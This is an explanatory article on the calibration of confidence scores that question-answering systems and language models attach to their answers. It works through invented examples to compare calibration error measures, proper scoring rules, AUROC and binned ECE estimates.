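# Calibration of forecasts that an answer is correct, and how calibration error is measured without assumptions about the data

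## What it means for a forecast of correctness to be calibrated

A question-answering system can give each answer a probability of being correct. These probabilities are calibrated if, for each probability the system gives, about that fraction of the answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Anyone who uses the probabilities to decide which answers to check by hand or discard is relying on calibration.

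The idea comes from weather forecasting. By the early 1980s, forecasters in the United States routinely gave percentage chances of rain. A single 30 percent forecast is hard to score, because it either rains that day or it doesn't. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proposed that, in the long run, 30 percent of the events to which a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance should occur. One attraction of this criterion for Dawid was that nobody has to decide what the "true" probability of rain on a given day was, or whether one exists. Many machine-learning researchers took up the subject much later, after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that image and text classifiers had become more accurate over the previous decade but much worse calibrated. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025),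 Lane counts about ten new measures of calibration a year since then.

### The definitions and a worked table

Let X be a question that the system has answered. The correctness label Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The confidence f(X) is the probability the system gives that its answer is correct. The calibration function, E[Y | f(X) = s], is the average of Y among answers given with confidence s. Because Y is always 0 or 1, this average is the true share of those answers that are correct. The system is perfectly calibrated if this share equals s at every confidence level s that occurs. Calibration at 0.3 is therefore undefined for a system that only uses the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5.

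Here is an invented set of 1,000 answers from such a system.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Share correct minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 340 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 0.7 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| All (mean 0.74) | 1,000 | 740 | 0.74 | 0 |

For now, we treat the shares as exact, as if the 1,000 answers were the whole population. The confidences add up to 360 + 280 + 100 = 740 expected correct answers, and 740 answers are correct, so the system's average confidence equals its accuracy. But two of its three confidence levels are off. At 0.9 there are 20 fewer correct answers than the confidences imply, at 0.5 there are 20 more, and the two errors cancel in the total.

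In medical statistics, *Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four grades of agreement, each of which implies the ones before it. The first, "mean calibration" or "calibration-in-the-large", is agreement between the average forecast and the overall rate. The second, "weak" calibration, also requires that the forecasts as a set be neither too spread out nor too close together. A standard check regresses the outcomes on the log-odds of the forecasts, where a slope of 1 is ideal and a slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too spread out. The slope for the table is about 0.6, so it fails weak calibration. The third grade, "moderate" calibration, is level-by-level agreement, which is perfect calibration as defined above. The fourth requires a forecast to be right for every possible combination of a patient's characteristics,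 which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian. Level-by-level agreement implies agreement on average because, if the share correct equals the confidence at each level, the weighted averages of the two must be equal as well. The converse is false, since the forecasts in the table agree with the outcomes on average but not at each level.

The difference between calibration and agreement on average matters to a user who acts on individual confidences. Suppose the user loses 1 unit by checking an answer by hand, which always catches an error, and 8 units by letting a wrong answer through. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1 in 8, or 0.125. At confidence 0.9 the stated chance of error is 0.10, so the user lets all 400 answers through. The real error rate is 0.15, so the user loses 480 units on 60 errors, when checking all 400 answers would have lost only 400. Gopalan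 and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate the general point with the decision to carry an umbrella. Someone who has only the forecast, and knows that it is calibrated, can do no better than act as though it were the true probability of rain, but this isn't guaranteed for a forecast that only agrees with outcomes on average.

Calibration cannot be tested on a single answer. As Lane points out, a confidence of 0.7 in one answer is off by 0.3 if the answer is correct and by 0.7 if it is wrong, so it never matches the outcome exactly. If ten answers each have confidence 0.7 and seven are correct, the confidence equals the fraction correct.

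### Reading a reliability diagram

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A dashed diagonal marks where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The invented table gives the points (0.9, 0.85), (0.7, 0.70) and (0.5, 0.60), so the system is overconfident at 0.9, calibrated at 0.7 and underconfident at 0.5. A line connecting these points is flatter than the diagonal, which is typical of confidences that are too extreme. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, a 2026 benchmark, reads the diagram the same way for recent language models. Its example of a point below the diagonal is a group of answers with 50 percent confidence, of which only 40 percent are correct.

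The diagram is simple to draw here because the system uses only three confidence values. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, contrast this case with the more common one in which nearly every forecast is a different number. In the more common case, the analyst must group nearby confidences before counting, and the diagram can change a good deal depending on the grouping. Numerical measures of calibration error have the same problem. Lane advises plotting each group at its mean confidence, because the midpoint of the interval is misleading when the confidences bunch at one end.

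The diagram alone doesn't show how many answers each point represents, as Guo and colleagues warned. The point at 0.5 is twice as far from the diagonal as the point at 0.9, but it represents half as many answers. Analysts therefore often print a histogram of the confidences underneath.

The other is chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw consistency bands around the diagonal to show where the points would usually fall if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Suppose the 1,000 answers are a sample. With 400 answers at 0.9, a 90 percent band runs from about 0.875 to 0.925, and the observed 0.85 is outside it. With 200 answers at 0.5, the band runs from about 0.44 to 0.56, and the observed 0.60 is outside too. If there were only 40 answers at 0.9 and 34 were correct, the share would still be 0.85, but it would fall inside the band of about 0.82 to 0.98 and would not be evidence of overconfidence.

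### From many options to one correctness label

Many systems choose among several options, such as diseases on a list or the four answers to an exam question. Such a system typically computes a probability for every option, and the probabilities add up to 1. We can reduce this to a yes-or-no label by treating the option with the highest probability as the answer and its probability as the confidence, and setting Y to 1 if that option is the true one. Everything above then applies unchanged. For open-ended answers, a human or automatic grader must decide whether the text is correct, and grading mistakes become mistakes in Y.

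The reduction discards information. Stronger definitions cover the whole list of probabilities. One requires calibration for each option separately, and another requires the entire list to be right at once. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, note that the last requirement becomes infeasible to achieve or check with as few as four or five options. They also object to the simple reduction. In their example, half of all patients hear that they most likely have disease 1 and the other half hear that they most likely have disease 2, each with confidence 0.6. The diagnosis is correct for 20 percent of the first group and all of the second. Average accuracy is therefore 0.6, and the system is perfectly calibrated in the sense used here, even though 0.6 is badly wrong for both groups.

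Gupta and Ramdas therefore propose that confidence should match accuracy among cases with the same confidence and the same predicted option. They found a real case similar to their example in a standard image classifier with ten categories. For pictures with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, accuracy was close to the average confidence of 0.545, but it was about 0.2 when the network predicted one category and about 0.9 when it predicted another. Their proposal suits a fixed list of options. Hardly any two cases share a predicted answer when answers are free text, so one would have to group cases by topic or type of question instead.

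### Three probabilities behind one number

A user who reads "0.7" next to an answer may take it for any of three quantities.

In the narrowest sense, a forecast of correctness is the chance that one particular response is correct. Once the response is written and the question has a settled answer, the response is either right or wrong, so an ideal judge would give it 1 or 0. A number in between reflects a judge's uncertainty about which it is.

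A forecast can also be about the chance that the model answers this question correctly over repeated attempts. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call the long-run share of correct responses to one question the model's expected accuracy on it. They use "response calibration" for comparing confidence with the correctness of one response, and "capability calibration" for comparing confidence with expected accuracy. The two are the same for a system that always gives the same answer to the same question.

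A language model's expected accuracy on a question can be far from the correctness of a single response. Yang and colleagues estimated expected accuracy by sampling 100 responses to each question. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a set of trivia questions, the questions on which one sampled response was wrong had expected accuracies anywhere from 0 to 1. If a model answers a question correctly on 70 percent of attempts and its confidence is 0.7, the error is zero when measured against expected accuracy, but the mean squared error against single responses is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which is the variance of correctness from one attempt to the next.

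The better target depends on the decision. A reader about to act on one response needs to know how likely that response is to be correct. An operator deciding how many attempts to run, before the model has produced anything, needs expected accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested the second case by predicting how often at least one of 64 attempts at a mathematics problem would succeed. For the model Qwen3-8B, predictions from the correctness of a single response had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.0005 for predictions from expected accuracy.

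The third quantity is the share of correct answers among all answers with the same confidence, and it is the only one that calibration constrains. The questions in such a group can differ greatly. Suppose a model has 0.7 confidence on a group of questions, and it answers half of them correctly on 95 percent of attempts and the other half on 45 percent. Its accuracy across the group is 70 percent, so the group is perfectly calibrated. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) describes calibration as a population-level guarantee because a calibrated classifier can give 0.7 to both an easy case and a hard one, and a user cannot tell from the number which is which.

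Yang and colleagues call capability calibration "perfect" only when the confidence equals the expected accuracy on every question, which is a much stronger condition than perfect calibration in the sense of the table. If the confidence depends only on the question, the calibration function is the same whether one averages single labels or expected accuracies, because the randomness of individual attempts averages out over many questions. The choice of target changes the calibration function when the confidence also depends on the response, as when a checker finds a mistake in one solution and gives it 0.1, then gives 0.9 to another solution of the same problem. In that case, X must represent both the question and the response.

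### Calibrated forecasts as averages over groups

How many perfectly calibrated forecasts are there for the same set of questions? A great many, and Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, give an exact description of them. Divide the questions into cells in any way at all, so that each question belongs to one cell. Give every question in a cell the same confidence, namely the average of Y in that cell. The result is perfectly calibrated, and every perfectly calibrated forecast arises like this from some division. In symbols, f is perfectly calibrated if and only if there is a function g, which assigns each question to its cell, such that

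f(x) = E[Y | g(X) = g(x)]

for all questions x, apart from a set that has probability zero of turning up.

To prove the equivalence, first suppose that f comes from averaging Y over cells. The questions with confidence s make up one or more whole cells, each with an average of s, so the average of Y over all of them is also s, and f is perfectly calibrated. Conversely, suppose that f is perfectly calibrated, and group questions with the same confidence into cells. By definition, the average of Y in the cell with confidence s is s, so f comes from averaging Y over these cells.

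The three confidence levels in the table divide the questions into three cells, and a forecast of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 for these cells is perfectly calibrated. Merging the 0.9 and 0.5 cells gives one cell with 460 correct answers out of 600, so a forecast of 0.77 (rounded) there and 0.70 in the remaining cell is also perfectly calibrated.

At one extreme, a single cell holds every question, and each answer gets the base rate, 0.74. This forecast is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Dawid had earlier noted the same of a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day. At the other extreme, every question is its own cell, and the confidence is the true probability E[Y | X]. If X is the question alone, this probability is the expected accuracy for a language model that samples its responses, and 1 or 0 for a system that always gives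 the same answer. Forecasts between these extremes can disagree with one another and all be calibrated. Gopalan and Hu remark that one calibrated forecaster may put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 percent and another at 30 percent, because they average over different sets of days.

A calibrated forecast therefore divides the answers into cells and assigns each cell its average of Y. Calibration requires only that these averages be correct, while discrimination is how well the cells separate likely successes from likely failures. This also explains why Gupta and colleagues call perfect calibration impossible in practice. A forecaster would need the exact average of Y in each cell, but a finite sample gives only an estimate, even when there is one cell and the average is the base rate.

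### Recalibration and distribution-free guarantees

If the cells are useful but their numbers are wrong, one can keep the cells and recalibrate the numbers. Recalibration uses labelled examples, meaning answers already marked correct or incorrect, to replace each confidence with a corrected one. Dawid traces the suggestion back to 1958, with the example that if it rains on 20 percent of the days for which a forecaster says 30 percent, one should read that forecaster's 30 as 20. For the table, this means reading 0.9 as 0.85 and 0.5 as 0.60. Dawid's reservation was about forecasters who correct themselves. A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, must already expect to be calibrated, so planning to adjust would be inconsistent with those beliefs. A user who corrects someone else's numbers does not face that problem.

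Two common methods fit a smooth curve instead of correcting each level separately. Both adjust z, the raw score that a system converts into a probability. In the yes-or-no case, z is the log-odds of the confidence. Platt scaling replaces z with az + b, where the scale a and shift b are chosen to best fit the labelled examples, then converts the result into a probability. Temperature scaling divides z by a positive number T, called the temperature. A T above 1 moves the probabilities away from the extremes. With many options, temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by the same T, so the highest score stays highest and the system's answer does not change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that in the yes-or-no case, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with the shift fixed at zero.

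The shift in Platt scaling matters in the table. Platt scaling fitted to the 1,000 answers changes 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to about 0.85, 0.71 and 0.59, which is nearly right at all three levels. Temperature scaling on the same log-odds does best with T at about 1.2 and gives 0.86, 0.67 and 0.50. It cannot change the 0.5 level, because the log-odds of 0.5 are zero and dividing them by T leaves them at zero. It also makes the 0.7 level, which was correct, slightly worse.

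Platt scaling does well here because the invented numbers lie close to a curve it can fit. Real calibration functions may not lie close to such a curve, and users seldom know their shape in advance, which is why we ask what can be guaranteed without assuming a shape. A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every possible distribution of questions, confidences and labels.

The distribution-free guarantees that Gupta and colleagues prove still assume that every labelled example, and every new question to which the guarantees apply, is drawn independently from the same distribution. Ten rewordings of one question are not ten independent draws, so a sample full of them holds less information than its size suggests. The assumption also fails if a system's labelled examples came from school exams and its users ask about tax law. Gupta and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for a change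 in the mix of questions, but it requires knowing, or being able to estimate well, how much more or less common each kind of question has become. It also requires that the chance of a correct answer to any given question has stayed the same.

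## Calibration compared with accuracy and discrimination

A forecaster who gives every answer the base rate, 0.74 in the table, is calibrated but uninformative. A user who has only this forecast and time to check 200 of the 1,000 answers would catch about 52 of the 260 errors by picking at random. The system in the table is miscalibrated, but a user who checks the 200 answers to which it gave confidence 0.5 would catch 80 errors.

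The opposite failure is perfect discrimination with poor calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100 percent confidence to every correct response and 99 percent to every incorrect one. If the 1,000 answers had these confidences, a user who knew the pattern could catch every error by checking the 260 answers at 99 percent. A user who took the confidences literally would expect about three errors in the whole set and check nothing. Accuracy cannot reveal either failure, because the answers are the same in all of these cases and accuracy stays at 0.74.

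### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a confidence x once the correctness label y is known. Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. The rule is proper if a confidence of p minimizes the expected penalty, whatever the value of p, and strictly proper if no other confidence does. A proper rule therefore gives a forecaster no reason to misstate their belief. The absolute difference between x and y is not a proper scoring rule. If p is 0.7, a confidence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but a confidence of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.3.

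The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and label. Its expected value for one answer is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on x, and the squared term is zero only when x = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty for a confidence of 1 in a wrong answer is infinite.

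Proper scores can also be interpreted in terms of decisions. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, construct them by assuming that a user takes the action with the lowest expected loss under the stated probability, and then measuring the loss that results. The user in the previous section, for example, checks every answer with a confidence below 0.875, while other users have other thresholds. In a later paper on the same diagrams, Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that the Brier score is an average of such losses, suitably scaled, with equal weight on every threshold between 0 and 1.

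### Splitting the Brier score

The formula for a single answer also shows how calibration and discrimination each contribute to the Brier score. Write c for the calibration function at an answer's confidence, and b for the base rate. Among answers with confidence s, the true share correct is c, so their mean squared error is (s − c)² + c(1 − c). Now average over all confidence levels. The average of c is b, and the average of c² is b² plus the variance of c, so the average of c(1 − c) is b(1 − b) minus the variance of c. Therefore

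Brier score = average of (s − c)² − variance of c + b(1 − b).

The first part is the calibration term, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecast. The variance of c is the resolution, which is large when the share correct differs a lot between confidence levels. The last part is the base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on accuracy. Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability", although a smaller value is better. Bröcker (2008) proves in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score splits in the same way, with another measure of distance in place of the squared difference.

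For the table, the parts are:

- calibration term: 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.003
- resolution: 0.4 × 0.11² + 0.4 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.14² = 0.0094
- base-rate uncertainty: 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924

The system in the table has a Brier score of 0.003 − 0.0094 + 0.1924 = 0.186. The base-rate forecaster's calibration term and resolution are both zero, so it scores 0.1924. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that a forecast beats this baseline only if its resolution is larger than its calibration term. The system beats it by 0.0064, or about 3 percent. Perfect recalibration would lower the system's score only to 0.183. The largest possible resolution is 0.1924, which requires separating correct from incorrect answers completely. The system achieves about 5 percent of that, so its main weakness is poor discrimination.

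### AUROC

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as one half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one, and random confidences would give 0.5 on average.

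The table contains 740 × 260 = 192,400 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 90,400 of them, and the two are tied in 63,600. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is (90,400 + 31,800) / 192,400, or about 0.635. Here are the forecasts discussed so far, all for the same 1,000 answers.

| Forecast | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
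|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.5 |
| The table: 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.186 | 0.635 |
| Recalibrated: 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.635 |
| 1 if correct, 0.99 if wrong | 0.255 | 0.192 | 0.255 | 1 |

Recalibrating the table leaves AUROC unchanged because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this for any strictly increasing recalibration. The higher of two confidences stays higher and equal confidences stay equal, so every pair contributes the same amount to AUROC as before. The proof does not apply if the recalibration creates ties. For example, giving the 0.7 and 0.5 answers their pooled share correct, 0.67, keeps the forecast calibrated but lowers AUROC to 0.614.

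For the same reason, AUROC cannot detect miscalibration. Dividing every confidence in the table by ten would leave AUROC at 0.635. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) therefore describes it as a measure of potential predictive ability, which a user can realise only after correcting the confidences. AUROC is also not a proper score in general. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) gives a case where a forecaster can raise the expected AUROC by stating probabilities other than the true ones.

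### Comparing models of different accuracy

So far the answers have been fixed. When two models answer the same questions, their accuracies usually differ, which makes a difference in calibration error or Brier score harder to interpret. The most common measure of calibration error is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between confidence and the calibration function. For the table, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04.

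Suppose two models both give every answer a confidence of 0.9, and one is right 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. Their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.3, and their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.33. The more accurate model scores better on both measures, although neither model's confidence helps identify which answers are wrong. The Brier score can be misleading even when both models are perfectly calibrated. A model that is right 95 percent of the time and always gives 0.95 has no discrimination, but its Brier score is 0.0475, far better than the table's 0.186.

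Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that published comparisons of language models have this problem. They extend the constant-confidence example to two models that have the same distribution of confidences on correct answers and the same distribution on incorrect answers, so they differ only in how often they are right. The Brier score is then a linear function of accuracy. Under typical overconfidence, higher accuracy also lowers ECE. Across 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the differences in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67.

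They propose three ways of comparing two models while controlling for accuracy:

- **Instance-Aligned** comparison keeps only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered incorrectly.
- **Distribution-Aligned** comparison keeps all the answers but reweights the more accurate model's correct and incorrect ones until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
- **Candidate-Aligned** comparison has each model state its confidence in both models' answers, so that both are judging the same set.

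The experiments covered eight pairs of open-weight models. Three pairs differed in size: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. Each of the other five paired a model with itself at two reasoning settings, using three sizes of Qwen3 and two of GPT-OSS. Each pair was tested on five datasets, two of factual questions and three of reasoning problems. Confidence came from a score the model stated, the probability it put on "true" when asked whether its answer was true, or agreement among ten sampled answers.

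With two measures and three views, this made 720 comparisons, and the ranking reversed in 265 of them (37 percent). On FreshQA, a set of factual questions, the stated confidences of the larger Llama model had an ECE of 0.33, and those of the smaller one had an ECE of 0.51. In the Distribution-Aligned view, the smaller model had the lower ECE, at 0.47 against 0.52.

At least one view reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of the 120 combinations of model pair, dataset and confidence method, and the Brier ranking in 84. But each combination had three chances of a reversal, one per view, and many of the differences were small. Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test, which counted a reversal only if the original and adjusted differences were both clearly distinguishable from zero and had opposite signs. Under that test, the shares fell from about 70 percent to 26 percent for ECE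 and 38 percent for the Brier score. Reversals are still common enough that a lower ECE is weak evidence that a model is better at judging its own answers.

### Whether accuracy control answers the user's question

A user who receives a model's answers wants to know how often those given a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The Distribution-Aligned view can misrepresent this. For example, a model that is right 90 percent of the time and always gives 0.9 has an ECE of zero, while a model that is right 60 percent of the time and always gives 0.7 has an ECE of 0.1. Reweighting the first model's answers to 60 percent accuracy raises its ECE to 0.3, so the miscalibrated model ranks as the better calibrated of the two. The adjusted figure describes a mixture of right and wrong answers that no user of the first model would see.

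*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) examines an earlier form of this problem, in which people judge forecasts only on cases with a particular outcome, such as financial crises. One simulation compared a forecaster who knew the mean of each outcome's distribution with an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to that mean. Their mean squared errors were 0.67 and 6.96 over all outcomes, but 2.12 and 1.61 on the largest 5 percent, where the extremist therefore appeared to be the better forecaster. The paper also explains why weighting a proper score by the outcome generally makes it improper. In the example above, reweighting gives each wrong answer a weight of 4 and each correct answer a weight of 2/3. The confidence with the best expected Brier score is then 0.6, even though the true chance of being correct is 0.9.

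Instance-Aligned comparison also selects questions by outcome, keeping only those that both models get right or both get wrong. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.9, another is right 60 percent of the time and always gives 0.6, and the first model gets right everything the second does. Both are perfectly calibrated on the full set of questions. Both are right on 60 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 10 percent, so each model is right on six-sevenths of the selected questions, and the second appears underconfident by about 0.26.

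Yang, Zhang and colleagues justify the reweighting by assuming that a model's confidence on correct answers, and its confidence on incorrect ones, would each stay comparable if its accuracy changed. A calibrated model would violate this assumption. If it moved to harder questions and its accuracy fell from 90 to 60 percent, its confidence would have to fall too. A developer may still want the two outcome-based views for a narrower purpose, to see how confident each model is when it is wrong. The Candidate-Aligned view does not select by outcome and suits someone choosing a model to check answers from several sources. Yang, Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic and recommend the Distribution-Aligned view as the default, but the Candidate-Aligned view is easier to defend for a user's purposes.

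Psychologists have a different way to separate self-assessment from ability. According to Servajean and Servajean, AUROC also varies with performance on the underlying task, since a model with little information about the answer has little basis for judging it. They recommend meta-d′, the level of task performance an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, which is then compared with the model's actual performance. This method requires a task with two possible responses. For open-ended questions, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measures the fraction of the uncertainty about correctness that knowing the confidence removes, which is about 4 percent for the table. These measures depend on good grading. Cacioli's automatic grader had missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's, and fixing it moved one model from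 first to third of four.

### What to report

Ferrer and Ramos would drop calibration error from evaluations. They call calibration "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for probabilities to be useful, and would measure it only during development, to find out whether a system needs recalibrating. Their best argument is that when one system has lower calibration error and another makes fewer mistakes, those two figures are not enough to choose between them, whereas a proper score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting readable rules from large classifiers, gives a real example. For the method with the lowest calibration error, average confidence and accuracy were both 0.72. RCProb's own method was overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.86, but had a much better Brier score.

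Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, object that a low proper score may reflect high accuracy instead of good calibration, and that different proper scores can rank the same models differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues found such a disagreement among solar flare forecasts. A Korean forecast had a better Brier score than one from Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its logarithmic score was infinite, the worst possible value. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend showing calibration, discrimination and overall performance side by side.

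The table suggests a stronger reason to report calibration: its system has a better Brier score than the base-rate forecaster but can still leave a user worse off. With the base-rate forecaster, the earlier user who loses 1 unit per check and 8 per missed error checks everything and loses 1,000 units. With the table's system, the same user trusts the answers at 0.9 and loses 1,080 units, 480 on their errors and 600 on checking the rest. If the user lost 5 units per missed error instead, the system would come out ahead, at 900 against 1,000. Ferrer and Ramos could fairly reply that the evaluator should have used this user's own losses as the score, which works when there is one user whose losses are known. But a published evaluation has many readers with different losses, and only calibration ensures that, for all of them, acting on the stated confidence will on average be no worse than acting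 on the base rate.

A user who cannot change the system in the table can still read its 0.9 as 0.85 if someone has reported the gap. Ferrer and Ramos also hold, however, that reporting calibration has no practical role if nobody can change the system. A proper score is the better basis for choosing a system, but people who will act on the system's confidences also need the calibration results, preferably for each confidence level. Medical researchers report calibration less often than discrimination. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63 percent of models came with a measure of discrimination and 36 percent with a measure of calibration.

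## Expected calibration error and the effects of binning

People who compare systems usually want to summarize the gaps between confidence and accuracy in one number, such as the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE for the table is 0.04, which is easy to compute because the system gives only three confidences, each to hundreds of answers. When nearly every confidence is different, the analyst has to group them, and the ECE depends on the grouping as well as on the system.

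### Three ways to combine the gaps

ECE belongs to a family of measures. For any p of at least 1, the ℓp calibration error is

(E |f(X) − E[Y | f(X)]|^p)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives ECE, and setting it to 2 gives the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. As p grows, the result approaches the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap at any confidence level that occurs. For the table:

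- ECE: 0.04, as before
- RMS error: the square root of 0.003, the calibration term of the Brier score, or about 0.055
- maximum error: 0.10

ECE is never larger than the RMS error, which is never larger than the maximum. The three are equal only if every gap has the same size.

ECE is the easiest to interpret. At each of two confidence levels, the number of correct answers expected from the confidences differs from the actual number by 20, which makes 40 in 1,000, or 0.04. The RMS error gives more weight to large gaps. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) prefer it in *Mitigating bias in calibration error estimation* because very badly calibrated forecasts tend to do the most harm. The maximum error does not depend on how common each confidence is, so it would still be 0.10 if only 1 percent of the answers had a confidence of 0.5.

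Names for these measures vary between papers. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) calls the RMS version the "calibration error", while *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) calls it the ℓ2 ECE. A "calibration error of 0.05" could therefore be any of several quantities.

### The binned estimate

Most analysts group nearby confidences with the binned estimate:

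1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into B intervals, called bins, and put each answer in the bin that contains its confidence.
2. In each bin that has any answers, compute the average confidence and the share correct.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Average these differences over the bins, weighting each bin by its fraction of the answers.

This gives a binned ECE. Squaring the differences in step 3 and taking the square root of the final average gives the RMS error instead.

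Equal-width bins divide the confidence range into intervals of the same length. Guo and colleagues used 15 of them in 2017, and in 2025 Sun and colleagues still described 15 bins as widely used. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers. If most confidences are above 0.9, equal-width bins put most answers in the top one or two bins and few in each of the others, while equal-count bins divide the range above 0.9 more finely.

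Other variants change which probabilities go into the bins. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for two of them. The static calibration error applies the procedure to each option's probabilities separately and averages the results. The adaptive calibration error does the same with equal-count bins.

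Per-option averages can look very small when there are many options. Suppose a classifier with 100 categories always gives its top choice a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly, but the top choice is right only half the time. Its ECE is 0.4. If the categories are all equally common and equally hard, its static calibration error is only about 0.008, because nearly all the probabilities in the average are close to zero and nearly right. Neither variant applies to free-text answers, which have no fixed list of options.

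Even the plain ECE depends on the number of bins. With a single bin, the estimate for the table is zero because average confidence equals accuracy. If tiny differences made all 1,000 confidences distinct and each answer had its own bin, the share correct in each bin would be 0 or 1, and the estimate would be about 0.356. Between these extremes, adding bins reduces one error but increases another.

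### Gaps that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a coarse bin had merged two groups of answers into the 400 at 0.9. The system gave 200 of them a confidence of 0.88, and 190 were correct. It gave the other 200 a confidence of 0.92, and 150 were correct. The system was underconfident by 0.07 on the first group and overconfident by 0.17 on the second. Across all 400 answers, the average confidence is still 0.90 and the share correct is still 0.85.

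With 15 equal-width bins, forecasts of 0.88 and 0.92 fall in the same bin, and the binned ECE is 0.04. With ten bins, the boundary at 0.9 separates them, and the binned ECE is 0.068, which is the true ECE. Fewer bins give a more accurate estimate here because of where the boundaries happen to lie.

Kumar and colleagues prove that binning never overstates the true error when the sample is unlimited. Within a bin, the binned estimate uses the absolute value of the average gap, while the true ECE uses the average of the absolute gaps. Positive and negative gaps offset each other only in the binned estimate, so it can't be larger than the true ECE. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Raising the absolute value to any power p of at least 1 keeps it convex, so the proof covers the RMS error too. The same argument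 shows that splitting existing bins into smaller ones can raise the binned error but never lower it. Going from ten bins to 15 moves the boundaries instead of splitting the bins, which is why the estimate could fall in the example.

Kumar and colleagues show that any bins fixed in advance can hide almost all of the calibration error. Suppose confidences are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51 and all fall in one bin. Every answer with a confidence below 0.50 is correct, and every answer above it is wrong. The average confidence in the bin is 0.5 and half the answers are correct, so the binned error is 0. But at each individual confidence the true share correct is either 1 or 0, so the gap is at least 0.49. If bin boundaries divide the range, the same construction works within each bin. When the average confidence in a bin is p, the answers in the lowest fraction p of its confidences are correct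 and the rest are wrong.

No real system is likely to behave like this, but the construction shows that a binned error of 0, even from unlimited data, puts no useful upper limit on the true error unless one assumes something about the calibration function within each bin. Later proofs show that every possible estimator has the same problem.

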